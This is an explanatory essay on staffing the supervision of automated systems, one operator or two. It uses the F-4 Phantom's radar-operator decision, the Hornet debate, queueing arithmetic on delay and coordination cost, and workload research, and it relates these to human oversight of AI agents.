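# One Operator or Two: Overload and Delay in Supervising Automated Systems, from the Phantom Fighter to AI

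## Two ways to use a second operator

Many machines run by themselves most of the time while a person watches and takes over when something goes wrong. Airliners on autopilot, power stations, drones and self-driving cars on trial all work this way, and software developers now supervise AI programs that write code similarly. Whoever sets up such a system has to decide how many people should watch it. The US Navy faced this question in the 1950s and put a radar operator behind the pilot of its F-4 Phantom fighter because it reasoned that one person could not both fly and work the radar. Airlines, hospitals and lawmakers have since faced the same question and answered it differently.

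Whether to use one operator or two has no single answer, because a second operator can serve two different purposes. Under a division of labour, two operators do different tasks at the same time, as when one flies while the other searches the sky with radar. Under redundant checking, they check the same thing, together or one after the other. Two radiologists may read the same X-ray, for example. A division of labour takes work away from a busy person, though a pilot who hands over the radar gets no check on the flying. With redundant checking, one operator may catch what the other misses, but each still does the whole job. Second readings double the number of readings a hospital has to find staff for, so they don't relieve a shortage of radiologists. Real crews often mix the two arrangements, which makes it hard to tell afterwards what the second person contributed.

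Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, sets out the arithmetic that makes redundant checking attractive. Suppose one inspector finds 70% of faulty parts, and a second inspector of equal skill works independently. The pair misses only the parts that both miss, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and so finds 91%. A third inspector would raise the figure to 97.3%. But two inspectors who overlook the same parts still find only 70% between them, so the second adds between 0 and 21 percentage points, depending on how independent the two are. Defence in depth, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a way to manage the risks of AI, also relies on independence. It uses several independent layers of safeguards so that if one fails, the others can still prevent harm.

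### Supervising instead of doing

Supervisory control is work in which a person monitors an automated system and steps in when necessary, instead of doing the task by hand. In February 1983, the US National Research Council's Committee on Human Factors convened nine experts, chaired by Thomas Sheridan, to discuss how to study it. The term comes from an analogy with a manager who gives general directions to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Under the group's strict definition, the computer must close the control loop itself, reading sensors and acting on the readings with only blanket authorisation from the person. A broader definition also covers computers that combine raw data into one display, or that expand a command into detailed steps without immediate feedback. The simplest case in the group's report is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming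 and presses the button that reopens the doors.

The supervisor's work is a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. A second operator can take over some of these steps or repeat them. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, tested the cycle against the work of 19 experienced developers supervising AI coding agents, which plan and carry out programming tasks from a description. Their revised cycle had seven stages, and the additions included waiting for the agent to finish and reviewing what it had produced, so delay and checking became separate parts of the job. In public discussions on Reddit, they also found developers who handed some of the supervising to other agents, making an agent the second checker instead of a person.

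### Workload, overload and delay

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's attention and time. The best-known way to measure it is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. Hart (2006) recalls in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* that its original focus was crew complement, or how many people a cockpit needs. By 2006, only about 1% of the 550 studies that Hart reviewed dealt with crew size.

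People who fill in the questionnaire rate six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. For each of the 15 possible pairs of items, they also pick the one that contributed more to their load. The number of times they pick an item, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight, and the score is the weighted average. Many researchers skip the pairs and take a plain average, which can change the score. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) found that the same ratings averaged 52 without the weights and 65 with them, though from only seven people.

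A high score does not by itself show that a job needs another person. Hart did not expect agreement soon on a "redline", a score above which workload is too high whatever the task. Ratings also don't always match performance. Someone may do a hard task well but under unacceptable strain, and a watch in which almost nothing happens can feel very demanding. Researchers therefore add other measures. They may count the events that the operator misses, or add a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on, and treat slow responses as a sign that the main work leaves little attention to spare. Engineers often use the utilisation ratio, the share of time that the operator is busy, which *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) treats as a measure of mental workload.

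Overload occurs when tasks arrive faster than a person can handle them, so some are done late, badly or not at all. *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels* (2016) models an operator of several drones who becomes more likely to ignore a request as requests pile up. AI agents raise the same difficulty. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), oversight gets worse when one operator has to monitor several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure. Too little work also does harm. *Scheduling a Human Channel* (2018) relies on the Yerkes–Dodson law, an old psychological rule that performance drops when workload is too low or too high.

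Supervisors of autonomous vehicles can have too little to do and then too much in the same shift. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes long periods of routine monitoring that dull attention, followed by a rare hazard that suddenly demands a lot of it. A second person could help with the hazard, but in the hours before it, the two would be sharing a job that already gave one person too little to do.

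Delay, or latency, is the time between information becoming available and someone acting on it. It includes both the wait while the operator is busy and the time spent handling the information. A second operator who takes over tasks shortens the wait, but one who must confirm every action adds more handling time and perhaps another wait.

### What two people cost each other

Coordination cost is the time and attention that operators spend informing, questioning and waiting for each other. Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2020), in *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration*, measured it by having people classify wildlife photographs from a national park in Mozambique. Everyone first practised alone, some on a general mix of animals and some on antelopes, which are hard to tell apart. They then classified antelope pictures, either alone or in pairs, with one partner entering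 the joint answer. By the last third of the test, people working alone were significantly faster than the corresponding pairs. On the hardest task, naming the species, antelope-trained people working alone had improved their accuracy by 40%, against 24% for pairs in which both had that training. Pairing someone who had only general practice with someone trained on antelopes did raise accuracy. Because the pairs had to agree on every picture, the experiment is evidence against joint checking but does not show how they would have done if they had split the pictures between them.

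Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, also affects how much checking a second person does. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction despite contradictory information. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite earlier work that ranks cognitive overload as the main obstacle to proper checking. This supports taking some work away from an overloaded operator more than it supports adding a checker who looks at the same aid. Both people may miss the same unreported fault, so calculations that assume independent inspectors no longer apply.

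Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when responsibility for it is shared. People clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope in a group than alone, and the effect is stronger when nobody can tell their contributions apart. Loafing can weaken redundant checking without removing its benefit. In one of Cymek's experiments, second inspectors who saw the first inspector's marks spent less time searching, yet the pairs still found more than single inspectors. Loafing can also occur when the partner is a robot. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch found that people who inspected circuit boards after a robot caught on average 3.3 of the 5 defects it had missed, while people working alone caught 4.2 of the same 5.

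### One queue, one operator or two

A small calculation from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, puts numbers on the trade between overload and delay. Suppose that requests for attention arrive at random and independently of each other, at an average rate of λ per minute. Handling one takes s minutes on average, and here s = 1. The handling times vary a good deal: most requests take less than a minute and a few take several (mathematicians call this an exponential distribution). Requests wait in line until someone is free, and none of them lapses. With one operator, the mean time from a request's arrival to its completion is

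T₁ = s / (1 − λs)

At 50 requests an hour, the operator is busy 83% of the time and T₁ is 6 minutes, 5 of them spent waiting. As the rate approaches 60 an hour, the denominator approaches zero and T₁ rises sharply. At 60 an hour or more, the line grows without limit and the operator is overloaded. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, study people who review the output of AI systems using a more general version of this formula, in which the wait also depends on how much handling times vary. If every request took exactly one minute, the wait at 50 an hour would fall from 5 minutes to 2.5.

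Now let two equally skilled operators share the line, each taking the next request when free:

T₂ = s / (1 − (λs/2)²)

When two operators share all the requests, the time at 50 requests an hour falls to about 1.2 minutes, a fifth of what it is with one operator, because a request waits only if both are busy. If the operators have fixed roles and each handles half of the requests, the time is slightly longer, at 1.7 minutes, because one can be idle while the other has a backlog.

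Redundant checking instead requires both operators to handle every request. If they do so one after the other, each is as busy as the single operator was, and each request passes through two lines, so the mean time is 2s / (1 − λs), or 12 minutes. If they check at the same time, the mean falls to between 6 and 12 minutes, because a request is complete only when the slower operator has finished.

So far, the two people sharing a line have spent no time coordinating. Suppose that talking to each other adds a fraction k to the handling time of every request, so that (1 + k)s replaces s in the formula for T₂. If coordination adds 20% (k = 0.2), each request takes 1.2 minutes of an operator's time.

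| Arrangement | Mean time at 6 requests an hour | Mean time at 50 an hour | Line grows without limit from |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | 1.11 min | 6.0 min | 60 an hour |
| Two sharing the line, no coordination cost | 1.00 min | 1.2 min | 120 an hour |
| Two with fixed roles, no coordination cost | 1.05 min | 1.7 min | 120 an hour |
| Two sharing the line, 20% coordination cost | 1.20 min | 1.6 min | 100 an hour |
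| Two who each handle every request in turn | 2.22 min | 12.0 min | 60 an hour |

At 50 requests an hour the pair still wins easily, with 1.6 minutes against 6. At 6 an hour it is slower than one person, 1.20 minutes against 1.11, because there is hardly any waiting to save and every request carries the cost of talking. Setting T₁ equal to the pair's time gives the rate at which the advantage changes hands:

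λs = 2(1 − √(1 − k)) / (1 + k)

For k = 0.2 this is 0.176, or about 11 requests an hour. A single operator would be busy less than a fifth of the time at that rate, so on these assumptions a second person starts to save time well before the first is overloaded. The saving is tiny at first and becomes large only as the single operator nears the limit. At 70 requests an hour, where one person can never catch up, the pair still finishes a request in about 2.4 minutes. If coordination doubled the handling time (k = 1), two people would have no more capacity than one and would be slower at every rate one person could manage.

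The 20% is an assumption, and data from AI agents provide only a rough check on it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that organisations of AI agents spent 12% of their total working time on coordination with one specialist agent and 30% with eight. By that measure, the example's figure is about 17%. Using 12% and 30% in the formula moves the crossover to about 7 and 21 requests an hour. Human pairs may well fall outside that range, and a practised crew should need to talk less than two strangers.

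The model also leaves out errors, which are the reason for redundant checking. In the table, a second check only adds delay, but in practice it may catch a fault that would otherwise come back later as more work. Bartolucci and Vivo include this rework and find that it can lengthen the line even where AI assistance makes the average task faster. They also show that reviewers who want to keep a crowded line moving have good reason to let more AI output through unchecked. Some coordination can also help. In *Avalon-M1*, teams that barely coordinated scored below average, as did teams that coordinated heavily.

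These formulas also leave out fatigue and boredom. They assume that an operator works as fast after eight hours as after one, and as well at 6 requests an hour as at 50. They also assume that both members of the pair are equally skilled, although a weaker partner might slow a good operator down and a stronger one might justify much more time spent talking. Alarms in a real emergency tend to come in bursts rather than independently, which makes waits longer than the formulas give. The pair also gains speed only from requests that two people can handle separately. When a pilot is deciding whether to abandon a landing, a second person in the cockpit can supply information or question the decision but cannot make half of it.

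## The Navy's case for a radar operator in the Phantom

The Phantom's second seat was mainly there to divide the work. Navy staff in the 1950s called the crewman who sat there the "radar operator", and the Navy later called him the radar intercept officer. The aircraft, then known as the F4H-1, was an interceptor that had to protect the fleet by meeting enemy bombers far out at sea, day or night and in any weather. Its main weapon was the Sparrow III, a missile that homed on radar waves reflected from the target. After firing, the pilot had to keep the fighter's radar on the target until the missile arrived.

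Three Navy reports, from 1952, 1957 and 1958, support only part of the explanation later writers usually give, that the Navy added a second crewman because it expected one pilot to be overloaded. The closest they come to an official statement of that reason is a remark in the 1952 report that a Navy office was "concerned" about single-seat night fighters in general. None of the reports contains a finding that one person could not handle the Phantom, and the 1958 report describes the benefit of a separate operator as a guess.

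### A comparison that never took place

Around 1950 the Navy's most advanced night fighter in service, the F3D, carried a pilot and a radar operator. Some plans for its successors left the operator out. Older, Berrien and Ringel (1952), in *The Pilot's Task in High Performance All-Weather Aircraft*, recount that this worried the Navy's Military Requirements and Development Branch because so many complicated tasks would fall to the pilot. The paper also describes the F3D's radar as too complicated for a pilot to operate while flying. But a second person added weight, which reduced the speed and endurance that an interceptor needs.

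The three researchers worked for the Institute for Research in Human Relations, which had a contract with the Office of Naval Research. The institute planned to observe F3D crews during typical searches and attacks and record each man's actions one by one. It hoped to learn whether a pilot could also do the radar operator's job, which parts of the work a machine could take over, and whether the Navy should concentrate on fighters with one seat or two.

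The researchers had to abandon this analysis. Squadrons needed their F3Ds for training, a third person could not safely fly along to observe, and the cramped cockpit left little room for cameras. The researchers also tried to get time on a flight simulator, but it ran only briefly before it was partly rebuilt. Meanwhile, radar manufacturers were already concentrating on one-man systems, some of which had reached the prototype stage. With the Navy's agreement, the institute stopped comparing crews and began advising the manufacturers on making their equipment easier to use.

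### What a lone pilot had to do

Older and colleagues interviewed ten radar operators and three pilots of the F3D, as well as test pilots and engineers working with the APQ-41, a radar for one-man operation. Users of the APQ-41 had trouble seeing targets. A line swept back and forth across the screen, and a target appeared as a small bright blip when the line passed over it. The smallest blips lasted about 10 milliseconds. Moving the eyes by 5 degrees takes 29 milliseconds, during which a person sees nothing, so someone could miss a blip by glancing across the screen. One experienced operator had to rest his eyes about once a minute. In daylight the screen was readable only through a hood, and a pilot looking into the hood could not watch the sky.

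A lone pilot also had to work both the radar and the throttle with the left hand, because the right hand flew the aircraft. On one single-seat radar still at the mock-up stage, about half of all pilots would have had to lean forward several inches to reach the buttons for locking on to a target.

Older and colleagues counted about 16 observations and actions between the pilot first seeing a blip and firing. The pilot estimated the target's range and direction, checked electronically whether it was friendly, judged its course and closing speed, and turned the aircraft if the target was about to leave the screen. The pilot then locked on, which made the radar follow the target automatically. To lock on, the pilot set a marker to the target's range with the left thumb, held down a button, steered a second marker over the target with a hand control, released the button and waited for a light.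 Finally, the pilot turned the aircraft until a dot on the screen was centred, watched the range and fired.

The researchers proposed removing the hand control. The pilot would point the aircraft to within 4 degrees of the target and lock on, which would reduce the count to 13 steps and leave the pilot's left hand freer for the throttle. They made these counts on paper and could not time the steps, so they did not know how many seconds the change would save. They recommended a flight test comparing the normal system with one whose hand control was tied down.

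Deciding whether to turn could take longer than any of the hand movements. Suppose a fighter is flying at 500 knots and a target flying at 450 knots appears 50 degrees to the left, at the edge of the screen. On more than three quarters of the courses the target might be following, it soon disappears from the screen unless the pilot turns towards it. On the rest, the pilot does better to fly straight ahead while locking on. The screen did not show the target's course directly, so the pilot had to work it out by watching the blip. Older and colleagues estimated, without measuring either figure, that this might take 10 to 20 seconds and that a delay of only five seconds could lose the intercept when the two aircraft were closing fast.

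A radar operator would have needed to watch the blip just as long, so a second person would not have removed this delay, but the pilot could have kept flying in the meantime. Radar screens of the time showed as many as six or seven symbols at once, which the pilot had to turn into distances and angles before deciding what to do. Older and colleagues thought a computer might instead give the pilot the numbers, or even direct instructions. They gave reasons to worry about a lone pilot's workload, but they recommended simpler controls and more automation.

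### How the Phantom's crew would share the work

In 1953 McDonnell, the Phantom's manufacturer, offered the Navy a fighter with interchangeable one-seat and two-seat noses. Navy officers brought the company new requirements for an interceptor in May 1955, and McDonnell added a second crewman to the design. The 1957 appendices to the Naval Research Laboratory's *Summary of Navy Study Program for F4H-1 and F8U-3 Weapon Systems* cite a McDonnell report from January 1956 whose title describes a two-seat aircraft. The second seat was settled before the laboratory studied how the crew would work.

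The most complete account of that work is an August 1957 memorandum by Charles Dodge, a consultant to the laboratory's Radar Division. Waterman (1957) reproduced it in full in *Design and Development Program for F4H-1 and F8U-3 Weapon Systems*. Dodge was recommending a design, so the aircraft that reached the squadrons may have differed from it.

In an intercept, a ship or an early-warning aircraft would detect the bomber and send the fighter towards it. The pilot's screen showed two lines, one starting at the fighter and the other at the target. The length of each line was that aircraft's speed multiplied by a time the pilot set on a dial. When the tips of the lines met, the fighter was on a collision course. An onboard computer redrew the lines as the fighter turned. If controllers on the ship had done the calculation, the pilot would have had to wait for several sweeps of the search radar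 to see the effect of a turn.

Another line on the pilot's screen marked the range by which the fighter's own radar had to find the target for a good chance of success. If the target approached that line before the radar found it, the pilot could slow down or change course to gain time.

Meanwhile, the radar operator searched for the target. The screen covered only the part of the sky where the target was likely to be, centred on its expected position, and the antenna stayed pointed there while the fighter turned. When a blip appeared, the operator used a joystick to enter the difference between its actual and expected positions, and locked the radar onto it. The operator also navigated.

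At first, the operator would also have to enter target data by hand. The computer needed five pieces of information from the ship: the target's distance north or south of the fighter, its distance east or west, and its altitude, speed and heading. The Navy was developing a data link to send them automatically, but the aircraft might enter service before the link was ready. Until it was, the ship would pass the information by voice radio and the operator would type or dial it in. Dodge expected the link to automate this task, which anticipated the later argument that automation made the second seat unnecessary.

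After the radar locked on, the pilot steered to keep a dot inside a circle, which shrank as the range closed because the aim had to become more accurate. The operator now monitored the attack, checked that the radar was working properly and watched for enemy jamming. The crew had begun by dividing the work, but by this stage part of the operator's job was redundant checking.

Dodge also wanted the pilot and the operator each to be able to overlay the other's display on their own in a second colour. The pilot could then help look for the target if the operator had trouble finding it, and the operator could help the pilot judge when to turn in. If one screen failed, the crew could continue, though with a lower chance of success. The overlay might also have reduced talking, since neither would have to describe a picture that both could see. Dodge did not estimate how much time the crew would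 spend talking.

About 11 of the 16 steps that Older and colleagues had listed for a lone pilot concern finding, identifying and locking on to the target. Under Dodge's scheme, the operator would do most of these. The comparison is rough, because the radars differed. The steps also come in a fixed order, unlike the random requests in the queueing example, so a second person saves time only where two steps can overlap. The pilot can turn towards the target while the operator is locking on, but cannot steer by the dot until the operator has finished, so a slow operator would make the pilot wait.

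### Twenty or thirty seconds

The laboratory's figures show how little time there was to share. Waterman gives two ranges at which a Mach 2 fighter would detect a Mach 2 target coming straight towards it: 12.7 nautical miles with the existing radar and 19 with planned improvements. (A nautical mile is 6,076 feet, or 1.85 kilometres.) These are the ranges by which the radar had an 85% chance of having found a target the size of a B-47 bomber. At 50,000 feet, the study takes Mach 2 as 1,940 feet per second. The time from detection until the two aircraft meet is the range divided by the sum of their speeds:

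t = R / (v₁ + v₂)

For the existing radar, this is 12.7 × 6,076 / 3,880, or about 20 seconds. For the improved radar, it is about 30 seconds. These times, and those in the table below, are calculated from the report's figures and do not appear in it.

The crew could not use all of that time, because the missile would not work if fired too close to the target. At an altitude of 50,000 feet, the study's formula for the shortest firing range is 8,000 feet plus the distance the aircraft close in 3.3 seconds. In a head-on attack, this is about 3.4 nautical miles.

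| | Detection at 12.7 nautical miles | Detection at 19 nautical miles |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the aircraft meet | 19.9 s | 29.8 s |
| Time until the target is too close to fire at | 14.5 s | 24.4 s |
| Distance left after 10 s for locking on | 6.3 nautical miles | 12.6 nautical miles |
| Distance left after 27 s of preparation | none | 1.8 nautical miles |

Waterman estimated that the crew needed 27 seconds to prepare. They would take 10 seconds to get from detection to lock-on and spend most of the rest correcting the fighter's course, since controllers could not direct it perfectly. With the existing radar, the two aircraft would pass each other about seven seconds before the crew was ready. With the improved radar, the crew would be ready just before the aircraft met, but a few seconds too late to fire.

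Waterman similarly concluded, from a more detailed analysis, that needing 27 seconds to prepare ruled out most attacks from ahead on a target as fast as the fighter. The laboratory nevertheless estimated that a fighter with the existing radar had a 46% chance of reaching a firing position head-on. The laboratory itself called this estimate optimistic, because it assumed that the pilot began a hard turn the moment the radar locked on, with no time to react or think. The radar would also sometimes detect a target well beyond the range used in the table.

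It is unclear how many of the 27 seconds a second crewman could save. Loughmiller, Ryon and colleagues (1958), in *Summary of Navy Study Program for F4H-1 and F8U-3 Weapon Systems*, addressed the belief that a fighter could go from detection to launch in three or four seconds. They put jet pilots in a cockpit simulator and timed how long they took to correct their course after lock-on. They also had a computer calculate the same turns without a pilot. In one case, both aircraft flew at about Mach 1.9. The radar locked on at 10 nautical miles, with the fighter approaching from 20 degrees off the target's nose and heading 30 degrees away from the right course. The crew could fire only if the heading error was 10 degrees or less, but even the computer could not get it below 27 degrees.

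A second crewman could have helped that attack only by finding the target sooner. After lock-on, the aircraft could not turn fast enough for the attack to succeed, however well the crew worked together.

### An "educated guess" of 12%

Loughmiller and colleagues studied the two-seat F4H-1 and its single-seat rival, the Chance Vought F8U-3. Both aircraft were to carry similar radars and the same missile, which made them well suited to a comparison of one operator with two. Yet most of the study assumed that the two radars performed equally well. Only "educated guesses" existed, they wrote, about what a separate operator would add. The general opinion was that the radar in a two-seat aircraft would detect targets at about 12% greater range. No test data supported this figure, and many people thought that a radar designed properly for one person would do just as well.

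In a head-on approach at Mach 2, 12% more range gives the existing radar another 1.5 nautical miles, or about 2.4 seconds, and gives the improved radar about 3.6 seconds. Loughmiller and colleagues estimated how the extra range would affect the fighter's chance of reaching a firing position. The figures below are for a Mach 2 fighter attacking a non-manoeuvring target, with both aircraft at 50,000 feet.

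| Radar | Target's speed | Direction of attack | Chance without the extra range | Chance with 12% more range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | Same as fighter's | Head-on | 46% | 54% |
| Existing | Same as fighter's | 30° off the nose | 52% | 60% |
| Existing | 80% of fighter's | Head-on | 47% | 66% |
| Existing | 80% of fighter's | 30° off the nose | 73% | 79% |
| Improved | Same as fighter's | Head-on | 75% | 84% |
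| Improved | Same as fighter's | 30° off the nose | 89% | 92% |

They called the effect of a separate operator minor. That is fair for the rise from 89% to 92%, but hardly for the rise from 47% to 66%. In these estimates, a second crewman helped most where the radar was poor and the fighter had a small speed advantage.

The estimates don't measure much of the effect of overload, because they cover only the operator's ability to find the target from farther away. They leave out the operator's help with navigation and with noticing enemy jamming, and the steadier flying of a pilot who no longer has to look into the radar screen. They also leave out the time crew members spend talking or waiting for each other to finish. If a lone pilot became so busy that he missed the target altogether, the loss could be much greater than 12% of range. Poor coordination between the crew could reduce or eliminate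 the benefit of having an operator.

Better equipment was expected to increase detection range more than a second crewman would. The laboratory's engineers estimated that searching a smaller area, filtering out more electrical noise and fitting a brighter screen would together raise the range from 12.7 to 19 nautical miles, or about 50%. They estimated a 12% gain from the brighter screen alone, the same as the guess for a second crewman. By May 1958 the contractor had flown a radar with some of the planned changes and a larger antenna, and had detected a jet fighter at 31 nautical miles. An earlier Navy test of the older radar had achieved 16.8, though under different conditions.

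The laboratory also considered having the radar sound an alarm when it picked up a signal. Tests had shown that the set could track signals too faint for an operator to see on the screen. The engineers rejected the idea because stray echoes would have set off the alarm too often, so for the time being somebody had to keep watching the screen.

### The choice of December 1958

The F4H-1 first flew on 27 May 1958 and its rival, the F8U-3, on 2 June. The Navy announced in December that it had chosen the F4H-1. Loughmiller and colleagues had found little difference between them as interceptors. If both kept to Mach 2 and their radars performed equally, they did about equally well against targets at their own height. The F4H-1 accelerated better, but the F8U-3 was more manoeuvrable and could fly about 4,000 feet higher, which helped against very high targets. On these figures, the case for the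 F4H-1 as an interceptor depended heavily on the second crewman's contribution, which nobody had measured.

The F4H-1 had other advantages. It had two engines, so it could return to its carrier if one failed, while the F8U-3 had only one. It also carried four Sparrow missiles, one more than the F8U-3. McDonnell had first designed it as a long-range attack aircraft, so it could attack ground targets as well, and later trials showed that it could drop conventional and nuclear bombs. The Navy could therefore use one type as both a fighter and an attack aircraft, an advantage that did not depend on its view of a lone pilot's workload.

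In January 1961, two years after the decision, an article on the Phantom in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, *Proceedings*, stated the workload argument clearly. According to the article, advances in electronics were making it harder for a lone pilot to handle the aircraft properly while making full use of its weapons. The article listed the two-man crew among the aircraft's merits, alongside its engines and weapons, and cited no test. It also described the Navy's acceptance of a two-seat fighter as a major victory over "strong sentiments", so many in the Navy had evidently not found the argument obvious.

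Later writers go further, saying that the Navy wanted two seats because of the cockpit workload and that the pilot of the F8U-3 was easily overwhelmed when he had to fly the intercept and guide the missile alone. Navy test pilots may well have reported this in 1958, but the laboratory's studies contain no such result. Even a clear difference in the flight trials would have been hard to attribute to crew size, since the two aircraft also differed in their engines, handling and cockpits.

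A direct test would have compared one person with two, using the same aircraft and radar, on how soon they found the target, how long they took to lock on and how often they failed. The analysis that Older and colleagues had to abandon would have been a start, though it covered only crews of two. The simulator runs of 1957 and 1958 measured how quickly pilots corrected their course, not whether a second person helped them. The Navy adopted the overload argument on professional judgement, with an untested estimate of the benefit. In May 1958, seven months before the Navy chose the two-seat aircraft, Loughmiller and colleagues still wrote that their results would need changing if tests proved that a separate operator made a significant difference.

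## The case for one seat, from the Crusader III to the Hornet

Chance Vought built the F8U-3, or Crusader III, for a lone pilot and relied on equipment to do much of what the Phantom's radar operator did. A data link would send target information from the ship directly to the aircraft. A computer would combine it with the radar's measurements and show the pilot where to steer, and the autopilot would hold the aircraft steady while the pilot worked the radar. Vought expected the system to track six targets at once and attack two of them. The pilot would still choose the target, lock on and decide when to fire, but would not have to brief a radar operator or wait for one.

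If the data link arrived late, the F8U-3's pilot would have had to enter target data by hand, a job the Phantom's pilot could leave to the operator. The Navy chose the Phantom in 1958, so no squadron tested the plan.

The US Air Force did put a similar idea into service. Its F-106 interceptor, which reached squadrons in 1959, had one seat and took guidance from SAGE, a network of ground computers that combined reports from many radars. The computers worked out a course to the bomber and sent steering commands by data link, which the aircraft's electronics could pass to the autopilot. This let the pilot concentrate on the radar for the last part of the attack. Computers and controllers on the ground did much of the second operator's job. That suited the defence of North America, where the radars stood in fixed places. A fighter far out over the ocean could not rely on the same coverage, and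 a pilot who lost the link had to take over the work immediately.

### The Hornet and the cost of talking

By the 1980s the aircraft itself could carry the necessary computers. The single-seat F/A-18 Hornet replaced Phantoms as well as the A-7 Corsair, a single-seat attack aircraft, so one pilot had to both fight other aircraft and bomb ground targets. Lieutenant Trotter, a Navy pilot with long experience of both the Hornet and the two-seat F-14 Tomcat, defended the choice in "One Seat Versus Two", an October 1986 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, *Proceedings*.

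Trotter's case began with the cockpit. Pilots flying alone in 1952 needed the left hand for both radar and throttle. Hornet pilots work the radar with switches on the throttle and stick, so they seldom have to take a hand off either. Software does much of the calculating, and engineers can add a new weapon largely by reprogramming the computers.

The argument about delay was more original. In a Hornet, the pilot saw the radar picture and decided what to do about it. In a two-seat fighter, the radar intercept officer saw things that the pilot's displays did not show and had to describe them over the intercom. The two then had to agree on what to do, often while closing on the enemy at more than 1,000 knots. A misheard or misunderstood word could be disastrous late in a fight. The problem grew when two such aircraft flew together, because four people had to coordinate instead of two.

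Trotter did not estimate how long an exchange takes. If it takes five seconds, the distance lost at a closing speed of 1,000 knots is

d = 1,000 × 5 / 3,600 ≈ 1.4 nautical miles

That matters less the farther away the crew finds the target. In an interview printed with the article, a Hornet squadron commander described finding opposing fighters 60 miles away in an exercise. If those were nautical miles, closing the gap at 1,000 knots would take 3.6 minutes, and a five-second exchange would use about 2% of that time.

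The Phantom's planners had far less time to spare. They hoped a separate operator would add 1.5 nautical miles of range, which is worth 5.5 seconds at 1,000 knots. A single five-second exchange would use up nearly all of that. In a head-on approach at Mach 2, the gain was only 2.4 seconds, and the same exchange would take twice as long.

These sums overstate the loss, because they treat every second of talk as wasted. The pilot can keep flying towards the target while listening. A lone pilot also needs time to make sense of the screen. In 1952, Older and colleagues put the time needed to judge a target's course at 10 to 20 seconds. The displays also caused some of the talk. If both crew members could call up the same picture, as Charles Dodge had proposed for the Phantom, the officer would have less to describe.

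Pilots also disagreed about how much the need to talk hurt a two-person crew. *A Study of USN Aircrew Attitudes Regarding Technology's Ability to Replace the Naval Flight Officer* (Britt and Cain, 1993) cites an earlier survey of Air Force pilots. Some who flew alone thought that having two decision-makers caused confusion and harmful delays, but those who flew with a second crew member rarely made that complaint.

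### What a second aircraft can replace

Trotter conceded that a single pilot could have too much to do. The Hornet's sensors gathered more information than its screens could show at once, so somebody had to decide in advance what mattered most for survival. A Hornet alone against a target defended by both missile sites and fighters would face "almost certain disaster", and most tacticians agreed that a two-seater alone would survive longer against the same defences. Two people could also keep a better lookout.

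Trotter replied that the Navy flew Hornets in pairs or fours, so studies that compared one single-seater with one two-seater underestimated how well the Hornet would survive. A second aircraft adds another pair of eyes, another radar and more missiles.

This answers the concern about lookout well, but the concern about overload less well. A wingman can watch the sky behind the leader, and can even point a laser at the target to guide the leader's bomb, but cannot sort the information on the leader's screens. The wingman also has an aircraft to fly, and the two pilots must still talk, now by radio, which an enemy can jam. A fair test would compare formations of equal cost, but Trotter gave no figures for that comparison.

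Cost favoured the single seat. By Trotter's account, training a Navy pilot cost about $1 million and training a second crew member cost about as much, with millions more in pay and pension over a career. Two-seat aircraft were also usually larger, which made them easier to see and took up more space on a carrier's deck. *Light Helicopter Family Trade-Off Analysis* (Hickman, Armstrong and Clesk, 1985), a study of crew size for the US Army, argued that the second person could repay the expense. If one second crew member in a flight of five aircraft saved an aircraft by spotting a danger in time, that would cover the cost of all five.

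Accident records support both sides. Hickman and colleagues report that the two-seat Phantom had a lifetime accident rate 42% below that of the single-seat F-8, and that the two-seat A-6 attack aircraft had a rate 43% below that of the A-7. But the two-seat aircraft also had two engines, while the F-8 and A-7 had one. Trotter's figures favor one seat, with 5.21 serious accidents per 100,000 flying hours for the Hornet and nearly 20 for the two-seat Tomcat when it was new. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the number of seats.

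### A simulator test and 290 opinions

In 1985 the Center for Naval Analyses had Navy crews fly one-seat and two-seat versions of the Hornet in a combat simulator, a kind of comparison the Navy had never made for the Phantom. The crews flew five missions against defences of varying strength. According to Britt and Cain, who summarise the results, the two-seat crews did better overall. If crew size made no difference, a gap that large would still turn up about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

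The case for two seats is weaker in the results for individual missions. At night, when a second person should help most, the two-seat crews did not attack significantly better. In bad weather the lone pilots did slightly better. General Dynamics, which studied the F-16 as a reconnaissance aircraft in 1987, did recommend two seats for night flights against strong defences, but added that a design improvement might let one person manage. Britt and Cain suspected that the two studies had set up the enemy's defences differently.

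Britt, an Air Force fighter pilot, and Cain, a Navy bombardier-navigator, were students at the Air Force Institute of Technology. For their own study, they sent about 950 questionnaires to the squadrons and staffs of six Navy air wings and received 290 replies, 153 from pilots and 137 from naval flight officers. Naval flight officers, such as radar intercept officers, operate an aircraft's systems but do not pilot it. The respondents flew the Hornet, the Tomcat, the A-6 or the EA-6B, a four-seat radar-jamming aircraft.

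The questionnaire covered six missions. For each one, respondents rated how far they agreed that a one-seat aircraft would succeed and how far they agreed that it would survive, then did the same for a two-seat aircraft. They answered first for the aircraft they flew and then for the next generation, which made 48 questions. They also answered six questions about whether new technology would reduce the crew's workload.

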